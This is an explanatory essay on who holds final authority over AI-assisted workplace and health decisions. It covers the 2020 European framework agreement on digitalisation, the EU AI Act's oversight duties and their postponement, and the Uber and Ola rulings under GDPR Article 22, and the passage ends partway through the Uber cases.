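# The human-in-control principle in AI-assisted workplace and health decisions: who holds final authority

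## What the human-in-control principle says and where it comes from

The human-in-control principle requires humans to keep control over AI systems at work. Europe's main employers' associations and its trade union confederation wrote it into a joint agreement on digital technology in June 2020. The principle is relevant to any decision at work involving software, such as who gets a shift or loses a job, which patient a nurse sees first, or whether an insurer pays for a treatment. Most of these decisions still involve a person, and organisations tend to cite that person's involvement as evidence that humans are in control. The principle does not specify who this person should be, what powers they need or who is responsible for a mistake.

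Even a small decision has several candidates. A shop assistant asks to move her Saturday shift to Tuesday. The shop's scheduling software checks the request against a sales forecast, finds that Saturday would fall below the minimum staffing level, and refuses. "The human" in control of this refusal could be any of these:

- the shop assistant herself, who has to live with the result and knows why she asked
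- the planner at head office, who operates the software and can see the forecast
- her line manager, who runs the shop on Saturday and hears the complaint
- the employer, which bought the software and set the minimum staffing level
- the supplier, which built the software and chose whether to include a button for exceptions

Final authority is the power to settle a decision, including against the system's output. If the planner can put the shop assistant on Tuesday's roster and nobody will reverse it, the planner holds final authority. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Someone without final authority may still be accountable. For example, the line manager may have to defend an understaffed Saturday, or a resignation, despite having had no say in the roster. To override is to decide against a system's output. Human review means only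 that a person, who may lack the power to override, checks the output before or after it takes effect.

The refusal is an AI-assisted decision if the software supplies a score, alert, ranking or recommendation and a person then decides. It is a solely automated decision if no person has a real influence on the outcome. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision, makes the two harder to tell apart. A planner who confirms two hundred refusals in a morning is formally involved in each one but may have no real influence on the outcome. Algorithmic management is the use of software to instruct, schedule, monitor or evaluate workers. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider develops a system and puts it on the market (here the supplier), and the deployer uses it (here the employer).

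### The agreement of June 2020

"Social partners" is the European term for the employers' and workers' organisations that negotiate agreements with each other. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and a liaison committee for professionals and managers signed the Framework Agreement on Digitalisation on behalf of workers. BusinessEurope, SMEunited (crafts and small firms) and CEEP (public services, now called SGI Europe) signed for employers. The employers' organisation IOE lists the same parties and says they presented the text to the EU institutions on 23 June 2020. The negotiations ran from June 2019 to March 2020, according to ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022), a passage-by-passage commentary that the union side wrote for its members.

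The European Social Partners' (2020) agreement covers four topics: digital skills, being reachable outside working hours, AI, and dignity and surveillance. It applies to all workers and employers, public and private, in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, including on online platforms wherever national law recognises an employment relationship. It does not cover self-employed couriers or hospital patients, although it does cover the nurses who treat those patients.

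The AI chapter fills a single page. In it the signatories call for a guarantee of "control of humans over machines and artificial intelligence" in the workplace. They describe trustworthy AI as lawful and fair, faithful to agreed ethical standards, and robust in both a technical and a social sense. They also admit that human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability can pull against each other. A list of measures follows for anyone who deploys an AI system:

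- follow the human-in-control principle
- assess the risks, including those to physical integrity and psychological safety, and those from confirmation bias and cognitive fatigue
- keep workers and groups free from unfair bias and discrimination
- make the system transparent and explicable, with effective oversight, and check for erroneous output

How much explanation people can expect depends on the context and how serious the consequences are, so the shop assistant could presumably expect less than someone facing dismissal. The mention of confirmation bias and fatigue deserves more attention than it usually gets, because these human weaknesses also affect the people who check a system's output. An adequate risk assessment would therefore have to examine the overseer as well as the software.

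A separate clause covers employers' use of AI in human-resource procedures, such as recruitment, evaluation, promotion and dismissal. The employer should provide information, and an affected worker can request human intervention, contest the decision, or do both, "along with testing of the AI outcomes". The published agreement places this clause in the chapter on dignity and surveillance; ETUC prints it under the AI chapter. Scheduling is not on the list of procedures, but the words "such as" allow the shop assistant to argue that it belongs there. Even if she is right, no wording obliges anyone to grant her request, sets a time limit, or gives the person who intervenes the power to change the roster.

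Mangan (2021), in *Agreement to Discuss*, a commentary in the *Industrial Law Journal*, observes that the signatories do not go into recourse for changing a decision. This is slightly too strong, since the worker can contest the outcome, but he is right that the agreement provides no way for a complaint to change the decision, which is what matters for final authority.

### Whom the agreement binds

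The signatories chose to carry out the agreement themselves, through the ordinary procedures of employers and unions in each country, an option that Article 155 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives social partners. Battista (2024), in *The European Framework Agreement on Digitalisation*, classes it as self-initiated and self-implemented because the European Commission did not propose it and the Council did not turn it into law.

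ETUC regards implementation as binding on all member organisations of the signatories, meaning the national federations. These commit to "promote and to implement tools and measures, where necessary", and ETUC notes that the first agreements of this kind did not include the words "to promote". The shop assistant's employer is not a party, so the principle applies in the shop only after a further step, perhaps a sectoral collective agreement, a deal with the works council or a national statute.

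The measures are matters to consider, even for the federations. Mangan contrasts this with the social partners' 2002 telework agreement, which defined telework and set out principles, such as that a teleworker's workload should match that of a comparable colleague on the premises. He attributes the looser style of 2020 partly to two setbacks: the Commission's rejection of a European agreement for hairdressers, and an October 2019 judgment in a case that a public-service union federation had brought against the Commission. ETUC's explanation is that employers cared most about the process of dialogue and unions cared most about the issues, so the text is a compromise that contains both.

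### What national organisations did with it

The members of the signatory organisations had three years, until 22 June 2023, to implement the agreement, and had to report every year. Battista reviewed the first two joint reports, for 2021 and 2022. Organisations in France, Italy, Slovenia, Slovakia and Lithuania reported nothing in either year, while those in Germany and Sweden contributed only to the first report. He says the absence of large countries with long traditions of industrial relations is probably the agreement's first failure. Most of the initiatives the others reported concern digital skills, and he describes cooperation between management and unions on AI as still "embryonal". One of the few AI projects he found is an Austrian guide of November 2021, based on the thesis that attention to human factors makes AI systems more successful. That is closer to advice on winning workers'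 acceptance than to a rule about who decides.

The third joint report, ETUC, BusinessEurope, SMEunited and SGI Europe's *Implementation of the ETUC/BusinessEurope/SMEunited/SGI Europe Framework agreement on Digitalisation* (2023), has more on some of the missing countries, with several pages each on Germany and Italy. In Belgium, sectors and sub-sectors had filed 29 collective agreements on the right to disconnect from work, and individual companies had filed another 340. On AI and algorithms, the country's National Labour Council wrote that it would soon begin to reflect. The two topics differed because Belgian sectors, or failing them companies with at least 20 employees, had to arrange for disconnection, while nobody had a similar obligation to arrange for human control of AI. Under the AI heading, Austria's organisations listed events, guides and a research project in which workers help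 to assess the risks of digital assistance systems. No measure in the Austrian or Belgian entries gives a particular person power over an AI system's output.

According to ETUC, the European organisations then held seminars in Dublin, Madrid, Warsaw and Vienna, and a closing conference in Brussels on 23 May 2024. They also set up an online collection of examples. A final implementation report was due in 2024, and the European Social Partners promise on their project website to post it there once it is adopted. If an organisation still fails to report or act after four years, the agreement provides for "joint actions" to identify the best way forward, which is a very mild sanction. Any signatory has been able to ask for a review since June 2025. The joint reports are tables of activities, so they are a poor guide to whether any worker has ever asked for human intervention under the agreement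 and got a different decision.

### A principle without a definition

The signatories did not define the human-in-control principle, although they defined other terms. For example, they explain "work organisation" as the distribution and coordination of tasks and authority. The phrase appears in the title of the AI chapter and again in the list of measures, where deployment of AI systems "should follow the human in control principle", with no explanation of what that means. ETUC's commentary on that measure only restates the phrase. EU-OSHA's *Framework agreement on digitalisation*, a summary by the EU's agency for safety and health at work, also uses the phrase without explaining it. The one sentence about control refers to control by "humans" over "machines and artificial intelligence" and names no role, rank or profession.

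The omission fits the design of the agreement. The European Social Partners set out a cycle of five stages for each workplace: build trust, map opportunities and risks, agree on a strategy, adopt measures, and evaluate them. Management and workers' representatives are supposed to clarify their roles and responsibilities at the fourth stage, so each firm chooses who "the human" is. This is reasonable, since a bakery with six employees and a hospital with six thousand could hardly share one chain of command. But it also lets an employer claim compliance by naming almost anybody. The signatories undertook to respect employers' prerogatives in the organisation of work, and Mangan notes that power over digitalisation has so far rested largely with employers.

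Readers of the agreement have filled the gap in different ways. Battista takes the principle to mean human supervision and a human choice about whether and how to delegate decisions to an automated system. OECD Global Deal's *European social partners agreement on digitalisation* focuses instead on single outputs, and describes protocols by which a person can step in to prevent or correct unfair or erroneous decisions. Two other readings are further apart because they differ on whose control the principle refers to.

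### Control over one's own work, or a person who decides

Researchers at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) interpret the principle in terms of workers' health. In *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) treat "human in control" as a worker's autonomy over decisions, timing and methods during a task. Occupational psychologists call this job control and have studied it for decades. In Robert Karasek's model, one of the best known, high demands do most harm when workers have little latitude to decide, but make for a healthy, "active" job when latitude is high. In Peter Warr's model, however, beyond a certain point more control starts to harm well-being.

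On this reading, the human in control is the worker who does the task, and the degree of control depends on which part of the task a firm automates. Niehaus and colleagues draw on a scheme by Parasuraman and colleagues that separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Automating repetitive and predictable work can preserve or even increase autonomy, but automating decisions that need expertise tends to reduce it. Results from an older scheme by Kaber and Endsley, with ten levels of automation, are consistent with this. Performance was best at low to intermediate levels, and in one of the arrangements that worked well, people and the machine shared the monitoring and planning while the human made the final decision. But in their survey of German employees, Niehaus and colleagues found that technology often makes the decisions and people carry them out.

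ETUC judges human control by whether a person made the decision. In its comment on the fairness measure, ETUC, one of the agreement's signatories, adds "the right to have a human make a decision", although the agreement's text there covers only bias and discrimination. ETUC's whole negotiating delegation helped edit the guide, so the guide is good evidence of what the unions wanted but weak evidence of what the employers accepted. The agreement allows its signatories to answer questions of interpretation jointly or separately, and the guide is a separate answer.

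An arrangement can satisfy one reading and fail the other. Suppose a warehouse manager reads every picker's file and personally decides on shifts, bonuses and dismissals, while a headset tells each picker which item to fetch, by which route and how fast. This satisfies ETUC's reading, because people make all the decisions about the workers, but not BAuA's, because the pickers have almost no control over their own tasks. Now suppose a home-care worker plans her own round and judges how long each client needs, but at the end of the month software ends the contracts of carers with low ratings and no person looks at the cases. She has a great deal of control over her work, as BAuA's reading requires, but the arrangement fails ETUC's because no person decides whether she keeps her job.

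The 2020 text gives some support to both versions. The signatories want AI to augment "human involvement and capacities at work", which fits BAuA's version, and they let a worker request human intervention, which fits ETUC's. ETUC's version is more useful for decisions about a worker, such as a shift or a dismissal, because it at least leads to a search for the person who decided. In health care the two can coincide. If a nurse may override an alert, she keeps control over her own work and her patient gets a human decision.

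### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Engineers and regulators use a different vocabulary, which classifies arrangements by when a person gets involved. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, take three terms from 2019 EU guidelines and illustrate them with clinical trials.

- With a human in the loop, a person takes an active part in the system's decisions as they happen. Software screens candidates for a trial, and a researcher checks its selections against each person's health and medical history.
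- With a human on the loop, the system works by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. Software processes reports of minor side effects and passes on the ones it cannot classify.
- With a human in command, people keep the ultimate authority over the system. Software predicts safety risks in a trial, and a researcher approves, changes or rejects its recommendations.

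Kandikatla and Radeljić's example of a human "in command" is much like their example of one "in the loop", since in both a researcher reviews individual outputs. The terms are easily confused, which is one reason to be wary when an organisation uses one to describe its safeguards. Elsewhere they define command more clearly, as authority over a system's objectives at the level of governance. In the shop, a planner who approves each roster is in the loop. A planner who watches a dashboard and steps in when complaints pile up is on the loop. The director who can change the minimum staffing level, or cancel the software contract, is in command. Even with all three in place, the shop assistant may find nobody who will look at her Saturday schedule. Mangan uses "human-in-command" for the approach the social partners took in 2020, which would make the human in the principle someone in the director's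 position.

Kandikatla and Radeljić want the form of human oversight to depend on the risk, with a person on the loop where little can go wrong and in the loop where the stakes are medium or high. They concede that review takes time, which an emergency may not allow. They also report two deeper objections. Green argued in 2022, about governments' use of algorithms, that people cannot perform the oversight that policies require of them, so such policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. He would shift the main burden from individual overseers to institutions. Ranisch and colleagues warned in 2024 of a "moral crumple zone", in which doctors and patients take the blame for failures caused by an opaque system. The term refers to the part of a car that gives way in a crash, and it fits a person who is accountable but lacks final authority.

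### What an overseer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports Sterz and colleagues' view that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The planner in the shop can illustrate each condition.

- Causal power is the means to step in. The planner has it if the software accepts a change to the roster, and lacks it if the only button reads "confirm".
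- Epistemic access is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it. The planner can see that the forecast treats a public holiday as an ordinary Saturday.
- Self-control means being in charge of one's own actions. A planner at the end of a double shift, too tired to read the screen, fails here.
- Fitting intentions are the motivation to do the job properly. A planner whose bonus shrinks with every exception has a reason to let bad refusals stand.

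Oversight requires all of these conditions, so it fails if any one is missing. An employer cannot make up for a missing override button with better training, for example. The conditions also depend on different people. The supplier builds the button, the employer sets the bonus and the length of the shift, and the planner supplies only part of the knowledge. Much of what looks like an individual overseer's failure may therefore result from earlier decisions by other people on the list.

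Faas and colleagues provide some evidence of how overseers experience the role. They asked four small groups of people with a background in computer science or psychology to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The discussions identified four needs, including a clear understanding of their own role and responsibilities and insight into how the system reached its grades. The workshops were small and the researchers analysed what participants said about their needs, so the study does not show how many errors such overseers miss. It does suggest that a person can accept the title of overseer without knowing what the job involves. Overseers are also workers, so BAuA's question about job control applies to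 the planner as much as to the shop assistant.

### Tracking and tracing

The four conditions describe one person in one role, whereas a philosophical theory of "meaningful human control" covers the system and everyone who contributed to it. The phrase became common in debates about autonomous weapons, and in 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control that apply to autonomous systems more generally.

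Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. For example, if an employer thinks that caring for a sick child is a good reason to swap a shift, scheduling software must take this into account to track the employer's reasons. Software with no field for it fails this requirement, even if the planner watches it closely.

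Tracing requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its effects. The refusal passes if it can be traced to a director who set the staffing level knowing that it would block most Saturday swaps. It fails if the supplier shipped the level as a default, the employer never looked at it and the planner does not know it exists.

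Neither condition requires a person to review each decision. A roster could meet both without any review, or fail both even if a planner approved every line. The theory is therefore a useful corrective to judging human control by the number of reviewers. However, tracing only identifies someone who is responsible, while final authority has to belong to someone who can still act. The responsible person may be a designer who left the company years ago and can do little for an employee who needs her Saturday shift changed this week.

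### Four questions for any case

For an actual decision, in a shop or in a hospital, four questions bring out who is in control.

1. Who can decide against the system? This is the question of final authority, and it needs the name of a role and a real power to override.
2. With what information and how much time? An overseer who sees only a score, or who has 15 seconds for each case, may hold a power that is close to worthless.
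3. Who answers if the decision is wrong? It may be the person who decided, or a colleague, an employer or a supplier who never saw the case.
4. Does the person affected know? The shop assistant can request human intervention only if someone has told her that software refused her shift, and whom to ask.

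## How the EU AI Act divides responsibility between supplier, employer and overseer

Unlike the social partners' agreement, the EU's AI Act makes human oversight of certain AI systems a legal duty. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must appoint people to oversee it. The Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties described here to 2 December 2027.

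Suppose the shop assistant's employer, a retail chain with 600 staff, buys a second system. It scores each employee's performance from sales, till errors, attendance and managers' ratings, and recommends who should become a shift supervisor. The system ranks the shop assistant 19th of 40 applicants, and she does not get the job.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists systems intended for decisions on promotion or dismissal and for evaluating workers' performance. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current text of Article 6. Under that article, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. The supplier could not escape the high-risk rules by arguing that a ranking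 merely prepares a manager's decision, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and the EU's definition of profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's performance at work. It is less certain that the software that refused her Tuesday shift is high-risk, since it works from a sales forecast and not from anyone's behaviour or traits.

### What the supplier must build in

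Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The supplier can build a safeguard into the software, specify one for the employer to carry out, or do both, depending on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The overseers whom the employer appoints must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it misbehaves (scores for new starters may rest on three weeks of data)
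- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether the gap between a score of 71 and one of 74 means anything
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure

The three verbs in the fourth item cover different situations. A manager disregards the ranking by judging the applicants as if it did not exist, and overrides it by promoting the person in 19th place. Reversal matters if the output has already taken effect. If the software emails rejections as soon as it finishes the ranking, somebody needs a way to withdraw them. Stopping a ranking is more complicated than stopping a machine, because the chain still has to choose its supervisors and so needs another procedure ready.

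The shop assistant gains less from this because the overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves the supplier room for judgement, and because Article 14 does not require a person to examine each case. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, Article 14 mostly secures causal power and epistemic access. The employer can still take away causal power. For example, a chain could buy software with a good override function and then tell its managers to override it no more than twice a year.

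Under Article 25, an employer also takes on the supplier's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel department that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants may well have changed the chatbot's purpose in this way. The original supplier must then help the employer, which has become the new provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus in the Official Journal of the European Union, specifies that this help includes information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. A supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

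### What the employer must do

Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define authority, but Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system's output, so the natural reading is that the employer must also permit them to do so. A junior administrator who can click "change ranking" but needs a director's approval each time would hardly qualify. Support presumably includes time, although the Act sets no minimum per case and the employer remains free to organise its own staff.

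The employer also has to:

- follow the supplier's instructions for use
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities if there is reason to think that it presents a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months

The duty to suspend is the most concrete intervention in the list, but it falls on the company with no indication of who inside it should act. Six months of logs is also rather little for promotions, because an employee may only begin to suspect a pattern when she is passed over for the second year running.

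Before using the system at work, the employer must tell the workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it. A separate paragraph requires the employer to notify individuals when a listed system makes or assists decisions about them. The shop assistant should therefore know that software scores her. The Act does not require the employer to tell her who can override the score, and it gives neither her nor her union a veto. National law may require more, such as consultation, and Italy has added its own rules.

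### What the shop assistant can ask for

Article 86 gives an employee a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The employer owes her this explanation, so it needs to understand the supplier's product well enough to give one. For the right to apply, the employer must have taken the decision on the basis of a listed high-risk system's output. The decision must also have legal effects or affect her similarly significantly, as losing a promotion and the pay that goes with it probably would. Finally, she must consider that the decision has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights. This depends partly on her own view, but she would have to connect the result to a right, such as equal treatment.

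A useful answer might be that the system ranked her 19th, mainly because of her attendance score, and that the regional manager read only the first ten files. This would also tell her, perhaps without the employer intending it, that the system in effect decided about the other thirty people. Whether their rejections count as human decisions is a matter for data protection law.

Article 86 entitles the affected person to an explanation, but not to a fresh decision or a meeting with someone who could make one. She can use the explanation in an internal appeal or in court, and under Article 85 she can complain to the authority that supervises the market for AI systems. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

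### Overseer, decision-maker and defendant

An employer could comply with all of this without settling who decides on promotions. The Act requires human oversight of the system, but the overseer need not be the person who decides which applicant becomes supervisor. A technician who watches the scores for anomalies can be a proper overseer with no say over any applicant. Article 86 refers to a decision "taken by the deployer", which identifies the company but leaves its internal rules to determine who in the company decides.

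The Act does not settle civil liability either. An employer that breaches Article 26 risks an administrative fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the shop assistant receives none of it. In 2025 the European Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not a lost promotion. She would have to bring a claim under national employment or equality law, normally against her employer. The employer might then try to recover the money from the supplier under their contract.

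That can leave the individual overseer in the "moral crumple zone". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also describes this danger. Article 26 offers some protection because it requires employers to give overseers authority, so an employer that fails to do so has broken the law. But the article does not give the overseer immunity.

### The dates after the Omnibus

The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026 and it entered into force three days later. The EU said the delay was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment.

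| Provision | Applies from | What the Omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14: design for oversight | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026; same wording |
| Article 26: employer's duties | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026; same wording |
| Article 86: explanation | 2 August 2026 | Not postponed, but it depends on a classification that is |

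The change to Article 4 affects overseers indirectly. Employers previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent and trained, so the promotion system's overseers will need more than Article 4 requires, but only from December 2027.

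The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth. None of the 47 recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union mentions a change to it, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, notes that obligations the Omnibus does not specifically address keep their dates. The right to an explanation therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1, which is postponed. The employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right has no effect before then. The shop assistant could reply that the legislators gave companies more time to meet technical requirements but did not change her right. The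 employer's reading seems to fit the text better, but a court may have to settle the question.

The Act also has a grace period that could last much longer. Systems already on the market before the cut-off date in Article 111 stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the Omnibus clarifies that this covers the whole type and model, so one lawful sale before the cut-off is enough to exempt later sales. The chain could in principle buy the same unchanged promotion software in 2029 and owe its staff none of the duties in Article 26. However, suppliers often update their software, and a significant design change ends the exemption. An employer that wants certainty can write the Article 14 and 26 duties into its purchase contract now.

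Supervision may also be divided. If the supplier built the promotion system on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the supplier while a national authority supervises the employer. A national authority that suspects the supplier can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues propose a framework for filling the gap inside the company. It came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, and distinguishes layers of oversight by what people in each can change. People in the real-time layer correct or reject individual outputs. Those in the systemic layer watch combined results, often over days or weeks, and can have the system retrained or its use redesigned. Those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual obligations.

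The hospital example assigns powers to particular roles. A radiologist overrides the AI system's wrong finding on a scan and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer reviews error patterns across patients. The radiology governance committee can restrict the system to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it and report to the vendor. One person may hold several roles. The radiologist, for instance, is both a user of the system and its real-time overseer.

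Gaube and colleagues also worked through a hiring system, which is much closer to the promotion case. It transcribes video interviews and scores applicants from 0 to 100, but transcribes less accurately when the sound is poor, especially for people whose first language is not English. The hiring manager sees a warning about transcription errors and can ignore the score. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness. Writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two formally designated overseers. Gaube and colleagues applied their own framework only on paper and did not measure whether organisations that use it make fewer mistakes. The exercise still supports writing the roles down, because they found the problem before the system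 was in use.

### A table for the promotion system

For the retail chain, the roles could look like this. Other divisions would also comply with the Act.

| Task | Who does it | Powers and information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Configures criteria and weights | Personnel systems manager | Supplier's documentation; no changes during a promotion round |
| Recommends candidates | The system | Complete performance data; no power to reject anyone |
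| Decides who is promoted | Regional manager | All 40 files and time to read them; freedom to choose any applicant |
| Reviews a contested decision | Personnel director, who took no part in it | Files, logs and the manager's reasons; power to change the decision |
| Reviews patterns | Internal auditor | Scores and promotions by group; direct access to the committee |
| Suspends the system | Chair of the AI governance committee, or a named deputy | Power to act the same day; a manual procedure to fall back on |
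| Answers to the worker | Regional manager, for the employer | A plain account of the ranking and of the reasons for the choice |

The regional manager has final authority here, but it passes to the personnel director if an applicant contests the decision. The auditor may need sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, to check whether the system disadvantages a group. The Omnibus now allows deployers to use such data to detect bias where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, but does not require them to check for it.

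Leaving the suspension row empty would be the most serious omission. Suppose the system stops receiving part-timers' sales figures and ranks them all near the bottom. The auditor notices within a week, but the personnel department thinks only the supplier can switch off a faulty product, and the supplier thinks the decision is the customer's. Meanwhile, regional managers fill another twenty posts. Everyone has done their assigned task, but the employer has still failed to suspend a system it had reason to think presented a risk.

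If nobody configures the system, the supplier's defaults determine what the chain regards as good performance. When no one has to answer to the worker, the regional manager sends the shop assistant to the personnel department, which tells her that the system ranked her 19th but not who relied on that ranking or why.

Naming two people for the same responsibility can be as bad as naming none. If the regional manager and the personnel director both sign each promotion, each may assume that the other has read the files. A second signature helps only if the second person checks something different, such as whether the manager considered applicants outside the top ten. Suspension is a partial exception, since giving two people the power to stop the system does no harm if either can use it alone. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, the technician and the compliance officers can each stop the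 scoring at their own discretion. But a specific person must still be responsible for noticing the problem and deciding when the system is fit to run again.

Assigning the same person to two rows also needs care. A regional manager can sensibly make a decision and explain it, but a personnel director who reviews complaints about a promotion she made is unlikely to find fault with it.

### The employer's duty for safety

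The chain can distribute every task in the table, but under the EU's 1989 Framework Directive on safety and health at work it must still, as the employer, ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". It keeps this responsibility even if it brings in outside experts, and even though workers have safety obligations of their own. It must also assess risks and consult workers or their representatives on how new technology will affect their safety and health. A supplier's declaration that its product meets the AI Act is therefore not enough to show that the employer has met its duties.

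A promotion score can be a health risk if it changes how people work. For example, staff may skip breaks if the score rewards speed at the till. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) reviews 216 sources on AI hazards to workers. Of these, 99 deal with stress, fatigue and more intense work, 93 with threats to workers' autonomy and voice, and 60 with inappropriate monitoring, management and selection. Only 14 of the 60 on monitoring and selection report primary research. The review gives an employer good reason to include the promotion system in its risk assessment, but it counts publications rather than injured workers, so it provides little evidence of how likely harm is.

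The same duty applies when the AI's purpose is safety, as with a sensor that warns of a dangerous lift or a forklift that brakes when someone steps in front of it. *Enhancing worker health and safety through AI-driven systems*, a discussion paper EU-OSHA published on 23 April 2026, covers the Act's implications for such systems. It came out three months before the Omnibus, so the current dates are in the amended Act. An employer cannot treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a task is safe. Someone on site, perhaps the warehouse supervisor, needs the power to stop work even when the system reports no danger.

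For machinery, the Omnibus has made the general duty more important. It moved AI in machines out of the main part of the Act and into the EU's separate machinery rules. The Commission must add requirements to those rules that reflect the Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The manufacturer of the forklift will therefore have to design its AI braking so that people can oversee it, while the chain that buys it may have no duty under the AI Act to appoint a competent overseer. If the braking fails and injures someone in the stockroom, the chain is still responsible under the 1989 directive.

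## When a human reviewer counts as the decision-maker: the Uber and Ola rulings

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article does not apply if the employer can show that a person took a real part in the decision. It therefore matters whether a human rejected the thirty applicants for supervisor whose files the regional manager never read.

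Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested this rule in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Between 2021 and 2023, two courts disagreed about whether the same team of Uber reviewers had really decided anything.

### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 is in effect a ban with three exceptions. A company may fully automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Consent is a weak basis at work because an employee may fear losing her job if she refuses.

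A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose computer refuses a customer a mortgage. The customer must be able to ask an employee to reconsider. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR can therefore require human review after an automated decision, but the person affected can lose these rights if someone takes part before the decision is made.

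Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities limit that effect. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token review does not count. Gellert and colleagues note that a decision remains fully automated if employees merely rubber-stamp it.

### A default judgment in February 2021

The drivers first won in a case that Uber did not defend. According to Butler's Guardian report, *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process* (2021), they said that Uber's technology had wrongly flagged them for fraud and that the company had given them no proper evidence. Personnel Today counts six drivers, five of them in the UK. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the Amsterdam district court treated the dismissals as solely automated and gave Uber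 one week to restore the accounts. Uber would have to pay €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000.

The court made the ruling in February and published it on 14 April. Uber claimed that it had learned of the case only shortly before, and applied to have the judgment set aside. Later commentary concentrates on the contested cases and does not report the outcome. The judgment was given by default, which a Dutch court does unless the claim appears unlawful or unfounded, so the judges had no evidence from Uber about its reviewers. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to what counts as a human decision, although it is famous as the first order to rehire workers dismissed by an algorithm.

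### The district court accepts Uber's account

On 11 March 2021 the same court decided three cases in which the companies did appear. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its software only produced a signal. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* describes how a specialised risk team then investigated, following internal protocols and using its own knowledge and experience. Two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. On paper this is a strong safeguard, because either of them could block a closure.

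The court found that people had made the decisions, but it did not test how the team worked. Gellert and colleagues point out that the drivers had not contested Uber's explanation, and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven. Since people had made the decisions in the court's view, the drivers had no right to learn the logic of the fraud software. Two of the four did win access to the personal data behind the decision, because Uber had never told them what fraud they were accused of, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

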